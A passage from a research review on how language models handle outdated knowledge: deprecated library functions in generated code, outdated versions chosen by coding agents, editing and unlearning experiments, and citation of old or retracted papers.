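The overall figures match closely partly because errors cancel out. Models used more deprecated functions than predicted in PyTorch, which supplied 40 percent of the prompts, and fewer than predicted in scikit-learn.

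Wang and colleagues suggest that models go wrong more often when old and new code look alike. In PyTorch, for example, the maintainers moved many functions to a new location in the library without changing how they work, so the surrounding code doesn't help a model choose between the old and new names. To test this, the researchers listed the variable and function names in the old and new snippets separately, then divided the number of names on both lists by the number on either. Two lists of ten names with two in common would have a similarity of 2/18, or 0.11.

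Their table mostly supports the idea. If we take the midpoint of each range of deprecated use, its rank correlation with similarity is 0.78, compared with 0.54 for the outdated share. A value of 1 would mean that two rankings agree completely. Similarity correctly places SciPy above scikit-learn. The exception is seaborn, which has the lowest similarity but a 20 to 60 percent rate of deprecated use. Without seaborn, the correlation with similarity rises to 0.95.

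Eight libraries are too few to establish that similarity is the better predictor, especially since three of them have only three or four function pairs. Similarity and frequency are also hard to separate. The similarity score can't exceed the length of the shorter list divided by the length of the longer one, so a library with far more new snippets than old ones tends to get a low score. And if similar code gives a model no hints about which function to use, the model may use whichever one appeared more often in the corpus, so frequency would still matter for those libraries.

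Comparing individual function pairs would be more informative than comparing libraries. The counts should also come from the model's own training data, since Wang and colleagues searched later versions of the repositories. This is possible for StarCoder2, whose underlying code collection, The Stack v2, is searchable. Prompting the model in plain words, with no code to continue, would then show what it writes by default.

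### Newer models and newer versions

In *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions*, Rasyidi and Faiz (2026) tested 17 models more recent than the seven in the 2024 study. The models wrote code for Qiskit, a library for programming quantum computers. Each prompt described one of 50 tasks in words and named one of three Qiskit versions, and the researchers ran the code on that version. Many public examples use version 0.43, from April 2023. Version 2.0, from March 2025, removed many of the older functions.

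All six closed models in the main comparison did better on version 2.0 than on version 0.43, even though version 0.43 was the most common. Seven of the ten open-weight models did better on version 0.43, as expected if models do best on whatever is most common.

| Model | Version 0.43 | Version 1.3 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 43% | 85% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 65% | 36% | 80% |
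| Kimi K2 | 57% | 42% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 | 35% | 4% | 13% |

Llama 3.3 has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, so it could not have learned about either of the later versions. Claude Opus 4.7 has a cutoff of April 2025, only a month after version 2.0 came out. Its high score is evidence against simple frequency matching, but weaker evidence than it looks, because much 1.x code also runs on version 2.0.

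Every model did worse on version 1.3 than on version 0.43. This may be partly because code that ran but produced a deprecation warning did not count as a pass. Some models may also write newer code than the user wants. GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's Codex tool, wrote code for version 1.3 that passed 25 percent of the time on that version and 69 percent on version 2.0.

Coding agents, which edit files and run commands by themselves, can look up which library versions are current. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave two agents 60 programming tasks that did not mention any library, and checked whether the versions each agent specified allowed the latest release. Claude Opus 5.5 specified an outdated version in 29 percent of runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39 percent.

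These averages combine very different results. For GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on code repositories, both agents relied on memory and were out of date in all 30 runs. For example, they specified version 4 of one common component when the latest was 7.0.1. For Python and JavaScript packages, they mostly used installation commands that fetch the latest release, and they were never out of date. For Java packages, Opus checked the online registry in 24 of 30 runs and was out of date in 6, while DeepSeek checked in 14 and was out of date in 19.

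This test is stricter than checking whether a model avoids deprecated functions, because an older release can still be usable. It also doesn't measure how common each version was in the training data. But it shows that the same model can be out of date every time or never, depending on whether its tools look up the answer.

### When the prompt contains the new documentation

Models in medicine often failed to use every detail of a new guideline in the prompt, and code models have similar trouble. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 changes to Python libraries (45 deprecations, 128 modified functions and 97 new ones). They gave 11 models a short description of each change, with or without the full documentation, and asked for an example that used the updated function. The models' knowledge ends in 2023 or earlier, before the releases that made these changes.

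With the description alone, 74.6 percent of the examples included some attempt to use the update, and 42.6 percent of those ran. Adding the documentation raised these figures to 92.9 and 66.4 percent.

The models improved the most on deprecated functions. They used the replacement in only 59 percent of cases on average, even though the description named it. With the documentation they used it in 95 percent, and after they were told to reason and check their work, only 3 failures remained in 495 attempts. Ashik and colleagues point out that 27 of the 45 deprecated functions predate December 2023, so the models may already have known many of the replacements.

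Old code made up a minority of the failures, which suggests that old habits were not the main obstacle. Across all three types of change, models still ignored the update in 195 of the 2,970 examples under the best instructions. Of these 195, 16 percent used only the old function and another 12 percent mixed old and new, together about 2 percent of all the examples. This somewhat understates the effect of old habits, because Ashik and colleagues counted ignoring a change to a function's parameters as an omission, not as use of the old function.

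Getting the name right is also easier than using the function correctly. Wang and colleagues tested a program that replaced the deprecated name whenever it appeared and had the model finish the line. The new line used the replacement in 85 to nearly 100 percent of cases but exactly matched the developer's line in only 31 to 48 percent. Many of the mismatches had the wrong arguments or return values. A model may therefore need more examples of a new function to use it well than to recall its name.

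### Editing and unlearning

Researchers have also tried to change what the model has learned. Model editing adjusts some of a model's parameters so that it gives a chosen new answer. Unlearning makes an unwanted answer less likely without specifying a replacement.

Two papers needed examples of models writing deprecated functions. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) started with 65,596 snippets whose developers had used the new function. When DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B always chose its most likely next token, it wrote the deprecated function for 1,072 of them, or 1.6 percent. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) started with the same number of snippets but drew five random completions for each, and the deprecated function appeared at least once for 7.8 percent. Five tries give more chances for a mistake, but the difference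 also shows that the old function often remains available as a less likely choice, even in new code.

Lin and colleagues compared ten editing methods on three models. Four were designed to edit facts, such as who is president, by locating where a model stores them. After these edits, the models wrote the new function in at most 9.4 percent of the edited prompts. A more general method, AdaLoRA, reached 98 to 99 percent on the same prompts, but only 58 to 74 percent on different code where the model had made the same mistake. It also changed which function the model wrote in about half of the unrelated snippets. A refined version, AdaLoRA-L, reached 74 to 84 percent on different code and changed far fewer of the unrelated snippets.

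The preference for a deprecated function thus seems to depend on many different code contexts, unlike a single stored fact that one edit can replace. Experiments on office-holders may therefore be a poor guide to outdated code. Poorly chosen settings probably do not explain why the fact-editing methods failed, since Lin and colleagues report that other layers and settings made little difference in preliminary experiments.

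Liu and colleagues tested unlearning on prompts where the model sometimes wrote the deprecated function. The best method penalised the deprecated completions. It also trained the model on its own most common alternative for each prompt, to protect its other abilities.

| Model | Deprecated function, before and after | Replacement, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 33.5% → 5.4% | 19.6% → 35.3% |
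| StarCoder2 3B | 28.3% → 3.8% | 13.6% → 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 30.2% → 2.0% | 16.2% → 19.6% |

A model can stop writing the old function without adopting the new one. Suppressing the old function in Qwen2.5-Coder raised the new one by a little over half of what the old one lost. In the other two models, the new function gained 6 and 12 percent of the loss, and the rest went to other code. Some of that code may be good, since programmers can often do the same job in several ways.

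Tran and colleagues found the same problem with a different unlearning method. On the set drawn mostly from old code, the method cut StarCoder2's use of deprecated functions from 57 to 12 percent, but the share of completions that used neither the deprecated function nor its replacement rose from 35 to 70 percent. When they also trained the model to prefer the replacement, it used the replacement 52 percent of the time instead of 19. But pushing too hard towards replacements can do serious harm. When Liu and colleagues applied AdaLoRA-L to their larger set of prompts, the models' scores on a general programming test fell by an average of 90 percent.

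Frequency does not clearly predict which functions are hard to unlearn. After unlearning with the best method, the three models still wrote deprecated SciPy functions in 14 to 21 percent of completions on new prompts, compared with 0.5 to 2.4 percent for TensorFlow. SciPy had the smallest outdated share in the 2024 counts, so it should have been the easiest to unlearn if large amounts of old code were the obstacle. A simpler explanation may be that there were too few SciPy prompts, since the published percentages imply that each model's unlearning used only about 45 to 80.

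The timing of deprecation fits an effect of the corpus. After unlearning, StarCoder2 still wrote the old version 3.5 percent of the time for functions deprecated before its training data ended, and 16.0 percent of the time for functions deprecated later. The figures for DeepSeek-Coder were 1.7 and 12.2 percent. Liu and colleagues suggest that training had reinforced the later group as valid code, with no sign of its deprecation. But that group contains only three functions for StarCoder2 and seven for DeepSeek-Coder, and nobody counted how often the old and new versions appeared in either model's training data.

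## Do models cite old or retracted papers?

In some tests, models cite older papers than human authors do, probably partly because their training data includes too few of the newest ones. They also cite retracted papers, often without a warning. In one test, ChatGPT gave favourable answers about claims from retracted papers two-thirds of the time.

References allow the most direct comparison between models and citation half-life, because we can calculate the median age of a model's reference list just as we can for a person's.

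### Asking for references

In the main tests, researchers removed references from published papers and asked models to supply replacements without searching the web. *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 on the introductions of 166 machine learning papers, which had 3,066 references. *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025) covered 10,000 papers from many fields, with 274,951 references, and gave GPT-4o only each paper's title, authors, year, journal and abstract.

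Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, took 1,746 papers on language processing and removed one sentence at a time. Six models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote replacements with the same number of citations. The original papers had 132,913 citations.

| Model | Citing papers | References found in a database | Age of real references, compared with human ones |
|---|---|---|---|
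| GPT-4 | 166, from 2022–2023 | 64% | older |
| GPT-4o | 10,000, from 1999–2021 | 43% | same median year |
| Six models | 1,746, from 2025 | 40–82% | older, by 1.6–3.3 years where the text disagrees with the cited work |

The two tests that found models citing older references than humans used papers published after the models' training data ended, so the human authors could cite work that the models had never seen. GPT-4o's training data covered the whole period of its test, and the median ages of its references and the human ones matched. But GPT-4o still cited too few papers from before 2000 and from the most recent years, and too many from 2000 to 2012.

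Missing training data is probably not the whole explanation. Algaba and colleagues report similar results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, whose training data included the machine learning papers. Liu and colleagues repeated their comparison using only cited works from before 2024, which could have been in all six models' training data. The age gap was still 0.4 to 1.0 years larger for citations that express disagreement than for other citations. But this doesn't show how much older the models' references were overall once the newest works were excluded.

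The invented references help explain the pattern. GPT-4o gave them such recent dates that its full lists, real and invented together, were more recent than the human lists. GPT-4's invented references were also closer in date to the human references than its real ones were. The models seem to have learned how recent references usually are without learning enough recent papers to fill a list.

GPT-4o invented references less often in the humanities and social sciences, which have longer citation half-lives, than in the natural sciences. Algaba and colleagues attribute this partly to the older works cited in the humanities and social sciences.

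### How old should the references be?

A model that cited papers in proportion to how often its corpus cites them would have much older references than these. Suppose a 2005 paper cites work from 2000. The reference was five years old when the author wrote it, but the cited work is 25 years old by 2025. On average, then, frequency matching would make a model's references older than those in a new paper by the average age of the papers in the corpus. If the literature doubles every *D* years and citing habits stay the same, that gap is

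*D* / ln 2 ≈ 1.44*D*.

With a doubling time of 15 years, the gap is about 22 years. Even with a doubling time of four years, the gap would be almost six years.

None of the three studies makes this comparison, but the largest gap Liu and colleagues report is 3.3 years, and the training cutoff may account for some of it. The models are therefore not just repeating the citations in their training text. The prompts gave them the citing paper's topic and year, and GPT-4o adjusted its references to both. Like the human references, they were most often to papers from the previous five years.

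This is evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis, that a model's output contains the same proportion of old material as its training data. It is weaker evidence about advice, because people asking for advice rarely give a date.

### A preference for famous papers

The models differ from human authors more clearly in how highly cited their references are. About 90 percent of GPT-4o's real references were among the top 10 percent most cited for their field and year, and over 60 percent were in the top 1 percent, more than twice the rate in human lists. For GPT-4, the median real reference had 1,326 more citations than the median human one, and the gap remained when Algaba and colleagues compared references from the same period.

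They suggest that models learn famous papers more easily because the training text mentions them more often. This fits the evidence that models recall frequently mentioned facts best. GPT-4o also often reused the same works. Of its real references, 29 percent appeared in its lists for more than one paper, while only 9 percent were in the reference list of the paper it was given.

Some papers are famous because they have held up, but citation counts don't distinguish them from famous papers that haven't. In the replication projects that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy examined, papers that failed to replicate had more citations than those that succeeded, so a model that tends to cite highly cited work could be more likely to cite the failures.

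Human reference lists are also an imperfect standard. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026), an AI judge rated the relevance of 9,204 references from 250 papers. Only 51 percent of the human references reached a score of 60, compared with 86 and 88 percent of those chosen by the two best search systems. Authors also cite papers for personal reasons. Liu and colleagues found that 7 to 10 percent of human citations went to the authors' own work or that of direct collaborators, compared with at most 1.6 percent for any model. Authors hear about their collaborators' new papers early, so the papers in human lists may be slightly newer.

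### Citing a paper to disagree with it

An old paper in a reference list does no harm if the text explains that the paper was wrong. Liu and colleagues had an AI judge classify each citing sentence as supporting, contrasting with or merely mentioning the cited work. The "contrasting" category includes contradictory findings and rival methods as well as criticism. The judge agreed with the majority of three human readers on 73 percent of 90 sampled sentences.

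Human authors wrote contrasting citations 19 percent of the time, while the models did so 11 to 17 percent of the time. When the original sentence was contrasting, the models wrote a supporting one in 12.5 to 31.1 percent of cases. They changed supporting sentences to contrasting ones in only 3.6 to 7.6 percent of cases.

For example, one paper cited work from 2024 to argue that language models lack a working theory of mind, the ability to understand what others think. GPT-5.1 filled the gap with an older paper, from 2023, and made the more favourable claim that such abilities can emerge in language models.

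About 10 percent of GPT-5.1's citations were contrasting, with or without web search, compared with a third of the human citations in the same sample. Liu and colleagues did not report whether search made the model's references more recent.

### Why retractions are hard to learn

Retracted papers make a cleaner test than old ones because a retraction has a date. Retractions are also unusually hard for a model to learn about, because the notice is one short text, while the paper and everything that cites it remain online. Suppose 100 passages cite a paper before its retraction and 50 cite it afterwards. Hsiao and Schneider found that 5.4 percent of post-retraction citations in biomedicine acknowledged the retraction. At that rate, fewer than three of the 150 passages would mention it.

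Publishers often add the word "retracted" to a paper's title, but copies saved earlier don't have it. Unlike a new guideline, a retraction usually doesn't replace the claim with a new one. The notice names a paper, so a model has to connect the notice to the paper and then the paper to its claim. A model might correctly report that a journal withdrew a drug study and still repeat the study's result when someone asks about the drug.

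### Does the model know about the retraction?

*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open-weight models without web access on 161 papers retracted before October 2023. The papers had all attracted unusual attention online, and the models' training data ran to mid-2024, so that data had a good chance of including the retractions. Thelwall gave the models each paper's title and abstract and asked directly whether the journal had retracted it.

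GPT OSS 120B recognised 18 percent of the retractions, Gemma 3 27B 16 percent and DeepSeek R1 70B 12 percent. When they recognised one, the reasons they gave were usually at least partly wrong.

These answers were not guesses. The models rarely claimed that a valid paper had been retracted. When they saw only titles and abstracts, they did so 28 times, against almost 49,000 correct answers. All three models recognised the same 14 retractions, whereas independent guesses at their individual rates would have produced an overlap of less than one. Those 14 may be the retractions that people wrote about most. Counting mentions in a public corpus would test this, but Thelwall did not do so.

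The models may also contain information about more retractions than their answers showed. The prompt included the instruction to answer "from its title and abstract", which could have kept them from using anything else. Their wrong answers often included the explanation that the supplied text did not mention a retraction.

In an earlier test, described in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to grade the quality of 217 prominent papers from their titles and abstracts, without asking about retraction. Each paper had been retracted or corrected or had raised other concerns. The model graded each one 30 times on the four-point scale that the UK uses to assess university research. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or a relevant error, and 73 percent of the papers had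 an average grade between 3 and 4.

The researchers also accidentally submitted two papers with the retraction notice in place of the abstract. Their scores averaged 1.01 and 1.13. The model may have given them lower scores because of the retraction, or just because a notice contains no research to grade.

### Does it believe the claim?

Thelwall and colleagues then took 61 claims from the retracted papers, leaving out papers retracted only for duplication or ethical violations, whose findings may still be sound. They asked GPT-4o mini ten times whether each claim was true. It called the claim true or likely true in 44 percent of answers, partly true in 13 percent, consistent with research in 10 percent and false in only 1 percent. In most of the other answers, it described the claim as uncertain, disputed or unsupported.

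One of the claims was that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known cheetah. The only fossil of the species was a forgery, and the journal retracted the paper in 2012. ChatGPT still endorsed the claim more than a decade later.

The two-thirds total is hard to interpret because the study did not include similar claims from sound papers, or claims that no paper had made, for comparison. A tendency to agree, like the one GPT-4o showed with invented medical recommendations, could account for much of the result, although GPT-4o mini is a different model and the questions were different.

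ChatGPT's answers were consistently sceptical about five of the claims. Three of these were about Covid-19 (ivermectin, face masks and vaccination). Thelwall and colleagues suggest that either ChatGPT's training data included a great deal about these subjects or it had special safeguards for them. The first explanation would fit an effect of the old share, but the study can't distinguish between the two.

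### Does it cite the paper without a warning?

Chatbots that search the web could check whether a paper has been retracted. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026), Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools between June and September 2025, including several that retrieve papers. They used the ten most cited retracted papers and five recently retracted ones. For each paper, they asked the tools for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether it had been retracted and why.

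| Tool | All five answers correct | Paper cited without a warning in the overview or list |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Claude | 7 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Gemini | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Perplexity | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Consensus | 0 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| SciSpace | 0 of 15 | 8 of 15 |

Consensus and SciSpace are made for researchers, but they did worse than the general chatbots at identifying retractions. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that the two tools rely on databases that are slow to record retractions. The scoring was strict, since calling a paper "controversial" did not count as identifying a retraction.

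The last column shows how often a tool cited a retracted paper. It doesn't measure how well tools recognise retractions, because a tool that never mentioned the paper counted as correct even if it had simply not found it. Fifteen papers are too few to rank tools that differ by one or two. Labenbacher and colleagues did not control when the tools searched the web, so we can't tell how much searching helps. Even so, the results show that access to current sources doesn't stop a tool from citing retracted papers if it doesn't check their status first.

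None of these studies measured whether a model recommends a method from a retracted paper. One of the 61 claims in Thelwall and colleagues' study was that green coffee extract reduces obesity. Someone who wants to lose weight is more likely to ask what works than whether that claim is true, and a model that would agree with the claim might never suggest the extract.
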